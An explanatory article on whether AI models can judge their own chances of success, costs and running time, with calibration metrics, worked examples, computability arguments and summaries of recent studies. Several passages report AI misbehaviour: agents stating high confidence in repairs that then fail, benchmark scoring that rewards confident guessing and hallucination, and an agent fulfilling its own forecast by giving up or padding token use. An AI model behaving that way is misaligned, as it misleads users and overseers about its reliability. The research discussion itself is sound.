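# Can AI systems judge their own abilities and costs, and can their answers be trusted?

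## The questions an AI can be asked about itself, and how its answers are scored

A software engineer with a broken login service may ask an AI coding assistant whether it can fix the bug, how long the repair will take and what it will cost. The assistant's answers are self-assessments, which are statements by an AI about what it can do, what it will need or how well it did. Since at least 2022, researchers have tested how well AI systems judge their own answers to short questions. Most research on how well they judge whole jobs, including the time and price, dates from 2025 and 2026.

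### Feasibility, cost and capacity

An engineer who asks an AI "Can you fix this bug?" is asking about feasibility, and the most useful answer is a feasibility estimate, the probability that it will succeed on that particular job. If she asks "How long, and for how much?", the answer is a cost estimate, given as an amount of time, text or money. Before she hands over any work, she may also want to know about the system's capacity, such as whether it is good with databases or how large a job it can manage. Once a job is over, she can see whether the bug is fixed and read the bill. A claim about capacity has to be tested on a whole set of tasks, and the result depends on who picked them.

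An AI can answer one of these questions well and another poorly. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a single prompt asked the system, at each step of a job, either to give a range for the tokens it still needed or to declare the job impossible. The paper scored the ranges and the judgments of impossibility separately, and scored both apart from success at the job. On one set of search tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet's ranges contained the actual number of tokens more often.

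What an AI system can do and how long it takes are easy to confuse because both can be measured in hours. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates them by "time horizon", the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *AgentTime* that this human working time stands in for difficulty. It does not show how long the system itself will run.

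### Why nobody knows an agent's bill until it stops

Coding assistants run on a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, which can answer questions and write code. The model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and the companies that sell access charge by the token. A single question to a chatbot costs the tokens needed to read the question and write one answer. An agent is a language model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again.

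*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loop raises the price of a job because the model receives the job's full history on every round, so the customer pays for the same text many times. Providers give a steep discount on text they have recently processed, but re-reading this discounted text was still the largest cost in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that Bai and colleagues analyzed.

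Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, write the total as

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k$$

where $C_k$ is the number of tokens in the $k$-th call to the model and $K$ is the number of calls. $K$ has no value until the agent finishes, fails or hits a limit. $C_k$ depends on everything that came before it: if one step adds $g$ tokens to the history and $n$ calls follow, that step adds $n \times g$ tokens to the later bill. An agent that opens a 5,000-token file with 27 calls still to go adds 135,000 tokens of reading, whether or not the file was any use.

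An agent's token use also depends on chance. It may open the right file first on one run of a task and last on the next. Bai and colleagues tested eight models, up to the generation of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that total tokens differed by as much as 30 times between runs of the same task. The customer pays for every run, including failed ones, and with this much variation even an ideal estimator could offer only a range.

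### Two meanings of "faster than a person"

An AI might produce a number sooner than a person would. It might also produce a usable number sooner, where the clock keeps running until somebody has good enough reason to rely on it. Suppose the engineer would need 20 minutes to size up the login bug herself, and the assistant replies in ten seconds. The assistant has certainly given a number sooner. But if she can trust the reply only after reading the code and forming her own view, she has spent 20 minutes and ten seconds, and asking has made her slower. The assistant gives a usable number sooner only if

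$$t_{\text{ask}} + t_{\text{check}} < t_{\text{person}}$$

Asking an AI for an estimate can itself be slow and expensive. A one-line reply takes seconds, but an agent that explores the code first spends money before it starts the task. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used under 6% as many. The forecasting program that Ouyang and colleagues built needs about two thousandths of a second at the start of a task, but it is a separate statistical model fitted to records of past runs, so its speed is not evidence of how quickly an AI can assess itself.

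Checking an answer usually takes longer than getting it. For a short job, the quickest way to check the assistant's answer to "can you do it?" may be to let it try and then run the tests. For a long job, the engineer needs a shortcut, and the natural one is the assistant's track record. If eight in ten of the jobs it gave an 80% chance have succeeded, she can use its next 80% estimate without redoing it, which spreads the work of checking over many questions.

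### Confidence before and after the work

A track record has to keep apart estimates that come from different moments. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish in-advance confidence, a success probability given before the attempt, from after-the-fact confidence, given once the answer exists. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the difference as

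$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

where $x$ is the task, $z$ the model's written reasoning, $\hat{y}$ its answer, and $c = 1$ means that the answer is correct. Suppose the agent would fix the login bug on six tries out of ten. The right in-advance confidence is then 0.6 on every try. Afterwards, a perfect judge would give 1 to each of the six good repairs and 0 to each of the four bad ones. A fall from 0.6 to 0.1 therefore need not correct an earlier mistake, since both numbers can be right.

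*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case much like the engineer's. The estimates were 72% before any code existed, 78% partway through and 92% on the finished repair, which then failed. In the paper's set-up, a separate agent built on the same model as the one doing the work makes the estimate, so "self" means the same model, not the same run.

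It is hard to get a true advance forecast from many recent models because they produce hidden reasoning before they reply, and they can solve a short task there before giving the forecast. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero in their short coding tasks.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measures need only two numbers per task, the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Even so, developers seldom publish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They also warn that a stated probability is only one sign of confidence. Others are hedging in the wording and the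 probabilities the model assigns internally to its next tokens, and these signs can disagree. The engineer sees only the text, not the internal probabilities.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies: of the tasks given 70%, 70% should succeed. To measure it, researchers sort the estimates into bins $B_m$ of similar probability and compare the average estimate in each bin, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of successes, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

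$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

**Overconfidence** is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

**Discrimination** is the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures, whatever the level of the numbers. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a much simpler reading than its name. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts it as a bet: draw one success and one failure at random, and bet that the success got the higher probability. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts winning pairs,

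$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} \mathbb{1}(s_i^+ > s_j^-)}{n_+ \, n_-}$$

where $s_i^+$ and $s_j^-$ are the probabilities given to the $i$-th success and the $j$-th failure, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of successes and failures. By the usual convention a tie counts as half a win.

**The Brier score** is the average squared distance between estimate and outcome, so lower is better:

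$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is hard to game. If a forecaster believes the chance of success is $q$ but states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which simplifies to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = q$. Since lower scores are better, a forecaster does best by reporting honestly, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) notes.

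Scoring also needs a rule for missing answers. *ConfidenceBench*, which uses four-choice questions, counts each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are.

### Ten tasks and two forecasters

Suppose an agent attempts ten invented tasks and succeeds at four. Forecaster A and Forecaster B each give in-advance probabilities for all ten.

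| Task | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelled label | success | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Update a version number | success | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Add a missing test | success | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Repair a date format | failure | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Add a search filter | success | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Speed up a slow query | failure | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Fix the login bug | failure | 0.70 | 0.40 |
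| Merge two customer databases | failure | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Move a program to another language | failure | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Trace an occasional crash | failure | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Forecaster A's estimates average 0.78 against a success rate of 0.40, so the overconfidence is 0.38. The calibration error can be computed with two bins, the five highest estimates and the five lowest. The upper bin averages 0.89 with 80% successes, a gap of 0.09, and the lower averages 0.67 with no successes, a gap of 0.67. The bins are the same size, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.38. Bins one tenth wide would give 0.42, which is why Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distrust calibration errors reported without a reason for the choice of bins. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a success and a failure, and A ranks all of them correctly except the search filter and the date format, so the AUROC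 is 23/24, or 0.96. The squared errors of the ten estimates add up to 3.04, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.304.

Forecaster B uses only the agent's average success rate, so it gives every task a 0.40 chance of success. Four of the ten tasks succeed, so overconfidence and calibration error are both zero. Every pair of a success and a failure is tied, so the AUROC is 0.50. The Brier score is (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16)/10 = 0.24.

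| Measure | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | A, with 0.38 taken off every estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error, two bins | 0.38 | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Brier score | 0.304 | 0.240 | 0.160 |

B scores better than A on three of the four measures, but it doesn't help in choosing which tasks to hand over. A is more useful because, as the last column shows, subtracting a constant from its estimates nearly halves its Brier score without changing how it ranks the tasks. No similar adjustment would make B useful, because its estimates give no basis for ranking the tasks. The correction to A is still crude. The lowered estimates are too low on the easy tasks and too high on the hard ones, which leaves a calibration error of 0.29. The correction also uses a figure, 0.38, taken from the same outcomes it is scored on, so a fair test would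 apply it to new tasks.

In one experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a dollar for each success and charged a dollar for each failure, so a task was worth accepting only if its probability of success was above 0.5. On those terms, a client who relied on A's raw numbers would accept all ten tasks and lose two dollars. A client who relied on B's numbers would decline every task and break even. Using A's lowered numbers, the client would accept three tasks, all successes, and gain three dollars out of a possible four.

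Ten tasks are enough to show how the scores are calculated, but far too few to judge a model. Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 100 real coding tasks and measured an AUROC of 0.62 for the predictions it made before starting, but the 95% confidence interval still ran from 0.50 (chance) to 0.75.

### Scoring an amount

Estimates of minutes and tokens need other measures. The most common is the correlation between estimated and actual amounts, which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size. If five jobs take 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 minutes and the estimates are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the correlation is 1 even though every estimate is five times too high. The median ratio of estimate to actual, here 5, shows that error. But it doesn't measure whether longer jobs get longer estimates,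 so estimating 6 minutes for every job would give a median ratio of exactly 1. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) therefore reports both measures. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long, with a correlation of 0.55. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had a median ratio of 0.78, far closer to 1, but its correlation of 0.18 was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. A forecaster who is ten times too high on half the jobs and ten times too low on the rest has no bias on average and is useless. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore take, for each task, whichever is larger of estimate/actual and actual/estimate, and average these factors geometrically. That forecaster would score 10, where 1 is perfect. They also fit a line through the logarithms of the estimated time $\hat{T}$ and the actual time $T$:

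$$\log \hat{T} = \alpha + \beta \log T + \varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon$ for the scatter around the line. If $\beta$ is 1, estimates grow in proportion to the real durations, and $\alpha$ captures a steady bias that a fixed multiplier could remove. If $\beta$ is well below 1, the estimates bunch together and no single multiplier will do.

Because the same job can cost different amounts on different runs, a range is often a better answer than one figure. Interval coverage is the share of tasks whose actual amount falls inside the stated range, and ranges offered as 90% intervals should achieve 90%. Coverage alone would favour absurdly wide ranges, so researchers score width as well. Ouyang and colleagues use an interval score, lower being better, which for a 90% interval is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the actual figure falls outside. Lin and colleagues give zero for a miss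 and otherwise one minus the width divided by the actual amount, with a floor of zero. For a job that turns out to need 350,000 tokens:

| Stated range (tokens) | Contains the actual figure? | Interval score (lower is better) | Score used by Lin and colleagues (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 300,000 | no | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 to 500,000 | yes | 450,000 | 0 |
| 250,000 to 400,000 | yes | 150,000 | 0.57 |

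Both methods rank the last range best. The interval score rates the wide range well above the near miss, while the method of Lin and colleagues rates it no higher. An engineer who only wants to set a spending limit would prefer the interval score, because the job would have finished within a limit based on the wide range, whereas a limit based on the near miss would have cut it off 50,000 tokens short.

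## What an AI could know about itself in principle

If a coding assistant estimates that the login repair will take 250,000 to 400,000 tokens, that estimate has five possible sources.

| Source | What it can supply | What puts it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the training data | How long such jobs take people, and what earlier AI systems could do | The release of the model itself, which the text predates |
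| Facts in the prompt | The date, the tools available, the price per token, a description of the model | Any change after someone wrote the prompt |
| Introspection, meaning knowledge drawn from the model's own internal states | Signs of whether it can recall a fact or has a workable plan | Each further step of the work, which changes those states |
| A record of past attempts | Success rates, costs and typical errors on similar jobs | A new model version, new tools or a new kind of job |
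| A trial run | The actual result, time and cost of one attempt | Changes to the code, and chance, since the next run may go differently |

A model's training data cannot include measurements of that model, because the text was written before the model existed. An assistant that relied on this text would tend to quote human working times, as the models in Garikaparthi's tests did for tasks they finished in seconds. It would also underrate itself on tasks it does better than the systems the text describes. Its developer can add a description of its abilities to the prompt, but that description is only as reliable as the developer's own tests, which may be very different from the engineer's code.

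A language model also has no record of its past work unless someone supplies one. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, contrast this with human forecasters, who write down their predictions, see how they turn out and correct for their habits. To supply such a record, they searched a store of graded answers for the five most similar to the current one and added those to the prompt. This raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC in judging whether answers by another model, Gemma3-27B, were right from 0.725 to 0.796.

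Only a trial run gives direct evidence about this job in this code. A complete trial would mean doing the whole job, but a partial one can be enough. For example, running the failing test and opening the login files may show whether the fault lies in one line or in ten files.

### What a model cannot observe while it writes

An estimate in minutes needs more information than an estimate in tokens. Roughly,

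$$\text{time} = \frac{N}{v} + W$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $v$ is its speed in tokens per second and $W$ is the time it spends waiting for tools, tests and the network. $N$ depends largely on how the model works, so introspection or a good record might help with it. The other two depend on equipment that the model cannot observe.

While a model generates text, it receives tokens but no information about how long each one took. According to Garikaparthi, it has human task durations from training and can have the current time from the prompt, but it lacks its own speed and the time elapsed since it began. In his example, 200 tokens of code take about 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service with network delay, and 20 seconds on a home computer running a compressed copy of the model. Speed varies even on one provider's service, because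 the provider processes many customers' requests together. Some providers also sell the same model in a normal and a fast mode, and inspecting its own internal states would not show the model which mode the customer had bought.

An agent can partly get around this problem by running a command that prints the time before and after a step. It can then work out the elapsed time from its history and estimate how long later steps will take, as long as the speed stays the same. Price is easier to estimate because it depends on the number of tokens and a published rate that the prompt can include.

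### What the halting problem rules out

An AI that knew its hardware exactly would still face a mathematical limit called the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Suppose a checker could always report correctly whether any given program would eventually stop or run forever. Anyone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker reports, such as running forever if the checker reports that it will stop. The report would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

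So no general method can predict every program's running time. A method that always gave the correct time, or "never", would also tell us whether any program halts, and no method can do that. Even an upper limit for each program, guaranteed to hold if the program stops, would be enough to tell, because one could run the program up to its limit and conclude that it would never stop if it was still running.

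Real agents have a cap on steps or spending, so they always stop. But a similar argument applies to predicting whether a program will finish within $N$ steps. If a predictor could always do this correctly in far fewer than $N$ steps, a program could run the predictor on itself and do the opposite, continuing past $N$ if the answer was yes and stopping at once if it was no. The predictor would then be wrong about that program. So no shortcut can be right about every program, and the only method that never fails is to run the program. Henry Rice's theorem of 1951 extends the halting result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, including whether a program does its job correctly.

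These theorems apply to methods that must be right about every possible program, including programs designed to make them fail. A forecaster who gives the login repair a 70% chance isn't claiming to be right about every program, and could be right about 99 jobs in 100 without contradicting Turing. Automatic tools have proved that certain parts of Windows device drivers always finish. Any given method will get some jobs wrong, but only measurement can show how often such jobs come up in an engineer's work.

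### Popper's argument and the machine that does the opposite

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a machine cannot fully predict its own future, even if every event follows strictly from earlier ones. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) divides his case into three arguments. The first is that a machine's complete description of itself would have to include the act of describing. The second is that a machine cannot hold enough information about itself for an exact forecast. The third uses Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper inferred that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to tell if its information at that time is consistent.

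Rummens and Cuypers reply to the Gödel argument that nobody has to build a machine that attempts such questions. A better machine would print an error message, and it could easily predict that message. They also say that the two arguments about information show only that a limited predictor has limits, and that Popper himself seemed to admit that his case was not fully convincing. Real AI systems are certainly limited, so those two arguments still count against a complete prediction of every internal step. Estimating one number requires far less, just as a commuter can predict her journey to within five minutes without describing her own brain.

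Later philosophers, among them Donald MacKay and Michael Scriven, found a stronger version. In the form Rummens and Cuypers give it, a predictor must announce by a fixed time whether a voter will choose 0 or 1, and the voter hears the announcement and always does the opposite. If $P$ is the prediction, a correct one would need

$$P = \text{not-}P$$

which has no solution. More knowledge or computing power doesn't help. The voter could be a simple program that prints 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1, much like the program in the halting proof. Some critics answered that a fast enough predictor would win the race to revise its forecast last. Rummens and Cuypers respond that the fixed deadline ends the race and leaves the voter time to react.

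Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Izolda Takács concludes that determinism is self-contradictory. Rummens and Cuypers hold that the voter's choice stays fully determined and that even the predictor can work out what will happen. It just cannot announce the right answer without making it wrong.

An agent that writes an estimate before starting work can also be influenced by it, because it rereads the estimate at every later step. Ordinary agents have no rule that makes them defy their own forecasts, so they could easily fulfil them instead. An agent that declares the login bug impossible to fix and then gives up has made its forecast come true. One that has predicted 400,000 tokens might keep re-checking finished work until it has used them. Either estimate would look accurate even if the agent had no self-knowledge. A tester can prevent this by taking the estimate from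 a separate copy of the model and hiding it from the copy that does the work.

### How much of the cost is chance

An agent's token use varies between runs of the same job, which limits how well even an AI with perfect self-knowledge could predict it. Suppose one job uses 50,000 tokens on half its runs and 150,000 on the other half, while a second uses 150,000 or 250,000, also half the time each. The best forecast before a run is the job's average, which is 100,000 tokens for the first and 200,000 for the second. Even these forecasts have a correlation of only 0.71 with the token use of single runs.

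The general rule takes a few lines to derive. Write the cost of task $i$ on run $j$ as $X_{ij} = m_i + e_{ij}$, where $m_i$ is the task's average cost and $e_{ij}$ is the part due to chance, which nobody can know beforehand. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the averages between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same task. A perfect forecaster states $m_i$. Because chance is unrelated to $m_i$, the covariance of forecast and result is just $\sigma_b^2$, and the correlation is

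$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the between-task share of the variance. In the example the two variances are equal, so $\rho$ is 0.5 and its square root is 0.71. No other forecast made from the task alone can do better. It can match the results only through $m_i$, and its covariance with $m_i$ can never exceed the product of their standard deviations.

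*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) applies the same ceiling to models that predict human ratings, and shows that the square of the ceiling estimates the correlation between one round of ratings and a repeat. For agents, the equivalent is the correlation between two runs, $\rho$. A single trial run therefore forecasts the next run less well than the ceiling allows, because the trial's own result is also partly luck. Averaging several trials helps, but each one costs as much as the job.

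| Between-task share of variance | Ceiling for any forecast | One trial run as the forecast | Average of four trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The highest correlation possible between an agent's predictions and its results depends on the tasks as well as on the agent. It is higher for a test that ranges from correcting a label to merging two databases than for one made up of twenty login bugs of similar size, because the tasks differ more. A correlation of 0.4 would be poor on the first test but might be close to the best possible on the second, so a reported correlation means little without some measure of how much repeated runs of the same task differ.

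This limit on accuracy applies only to forecasts made before the run. Once an agent has started, a revised estimate can account for what has happened so far. Forecasts of success have a similar limit. If an agent would fix a login bug on six tries out of ten, the correct forecast beforehand is 60%, and its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If every job in a set had exactly that chance of success, even a perfect forecaster would have an AUROC of 0.5, because no job would be more likely to succeed than another.

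### Tests that reward a guess

An AI could have good reason to doubt that it will be right and still not express the doubt, if its development rewarded guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this happens. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $p$ on average by answering and zero by declining, so it maximizes its average score by always guessing, however small $p$ is. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

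Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine used all-or-nothing scoring. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which has agents repair real software and runs tests on the result. An agent that reports "I can't fix this" gets the same score there as one that submits a broken repair. Kalai and colleagues argue that these scores sustain confident guessing because developers compare and choose models partly by them.

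*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper by the same researchers (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

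Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.75 a wrong answer costs three points, and at 0.9 it costs nine.

One objection is that many wrong answers are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can repeat common human misconceptions, and a model confident in a misconception would answer however heavily wrong answers were penalized. Test scores are probably not the only incentive either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes the problem to training on human ratings, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If that is right, changing the tests would not fully solve the problem.

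The remedy has had mixed results. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried it on twelve versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were reacting to the wording and hardly at all to the stakes. Moon also reports that the four larger models in the 2026 paper declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they scored below a model that declined every question, which means that fewer than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, were right. Rewarding models for declining during training seems to work better than instructing them in the prompt. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To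 Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

The argument explains why a model would attempt a job it is likely to fail, but not why it would put its chance of success at 90%. The usual tests don't score stated probabilities, so a model could always attempt the job and honestly give itself a 20% chance without losing any points. Overconfident percentages need some further cause, such as raters preferring confident answers or a shortage of feedback on past forecasts.

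### Whether the system doing the job is its best judge

An AI's access to its own internal states gives some reason to ask it about its chances of success when the outcome depends on something private, such as whether it can recall a particular fact. But much of what determines whether a code repair succeeds is public, including how tangled the code is and how similar repairs went before. Hardware speed is also easier to observe from outside the model than from inside it.

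Xiao and colleagues tested the claim with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on exam questions from many subjects. They trained each model to predict, from a question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own successes with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen, which was stronger on these questions, judged both models' answers more accurately. Having a record of graded answers to learn from mattered more than which model did the judging. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained on the graded answers of eight models, predicted Llama3-70B's successes better than Llama's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher.

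Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons hide some self-knowledge. Different models tend to get the same questions right, about 80% of the time on factual questions, so one model's internal states also predict another's success fairly well. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from either its own internal states or those of another model reading the same question. They then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own states gave better predictions on factual questions, by about 5%, but gave no advantage in mathematics. The models were small (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B), and the classifiers read their internal states directly, so what the models write when asked might not reflect this self-knowledge.

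Both experiments used short questions, where recall matters a lot. In a long repair, many other things can go wrong, so the model's private advantage probably matters less. Once work has begun, the agent has evidence about the current run, such as which files it has opened and which tests have failed, but anyone who reads its log has the same evidence. A forecaster with good records of similar jobs would therefore probably make better predictions than an assistant with none. The same model could be that forecaster if someone kept the records and put them in its prompt.

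## Experiments on whether models know what they know

If an AI has private information about its own chances of success, short factual questions should reveal it, because success on them depends on little besides recall.

### How Anthropic trained a model to rate its own knowledge

Much later work builds on the experiments in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They used four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer again and asked whether it was true or false. They took the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence in the answer. These estimates were poorly calibrated until the prompt included worked examples of the same kind of task,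 which made them fairly well calibrated.

Getting the model's confidence before it answered took more work. The model wrote 30 answers to each question in a large trivia set, with some randomness so they could differ. If 20 of the 30 were right, the correct confidence in advance for that question was two thirds. The researchers then added an output to the network and trained the model until that output predicted the share of right answers from the question alone. They called this number P(IK), for the probability that "I know". The model never wrote it as a percentage. The researchers also tried training the model to write its confidence in words, but saw no major gains in early trials.

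The 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table gives its AUROC on those questions and on other kinds of task, first for a version trained only on trivia, then for one trained on all the tasks except the word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
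| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Short Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia gave the model some ability to rank other kinds of questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but the probabilities themselves were often wrong. In arithmetic the ranking was excellent, yet the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.194, compared with 0.042 for the version trained on arithmetic. The trivia-trained model was mostly underconfident on other tasks, and on story completion it gave low probabilities to almost everything.

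P(IK) also increased when the prompt contained relevant information. The 52-billion-parameter model estimated an 18% chance that it could name the state whose rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%, although its P(IK) training had never included such articles.

A model's P(IK) could be high because the model knows the answer or because the question is easy. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was about 0.47 on the questions it alone could answer and about 0.41 on those only the other could answer. The gap is small, so P(IK) seems to have measured mostly how hard a question was for any model. This is consistent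 with the slight advantage on factual questions that Ashuach and colleagues found four years later.

### From internal signals to written percentages

Most of the 2022 tests used models trained only to predict text. Chatbots are trained further on human ratings, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models with this training looked badly miscalibrated. A single fixed adjustment that made the models' internal probabilities less extreme largely corrected this. Chatbot users cannot make this adjustment because they see only the percentage the chatbot writes.

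*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares the confidence that models write with the internal probabilities of their answers, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and other older models. Every model wrote a confidence above 80% whether its answer was right or wrong, and GPT-3.5 typically wrote 100%. The internal probabilities were also high, but they were more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. They therefore contained some information about the models' errors that was missing from the written percentages.

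Later models write better-calibrated confidence percentages. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, none newer than the generation of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but most models were underconfident on the easier question sets.

One of their tests shows why. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The real probability rose by 82 points between the two ranges, but stated confidence rose by only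 46. A forecaster whose confidence varies too little with difficulty will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people also tend to be. Average overconfidence therefore depends partly on how hard the researchers made the test.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did much better on this test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for ordinary chat models. They also rounded less, giving a multiple of 5% in 61% of their answers, compared with 91% for chat models.

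Results from autumn 2026 depend heavily on the kind of question. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, but the models made only nine and eight errors, so both figures are uncertain. When the models were asked again about the same answer in equivalent words, their confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. If answers were accepted at 80% confidence or above, the new wording reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions.

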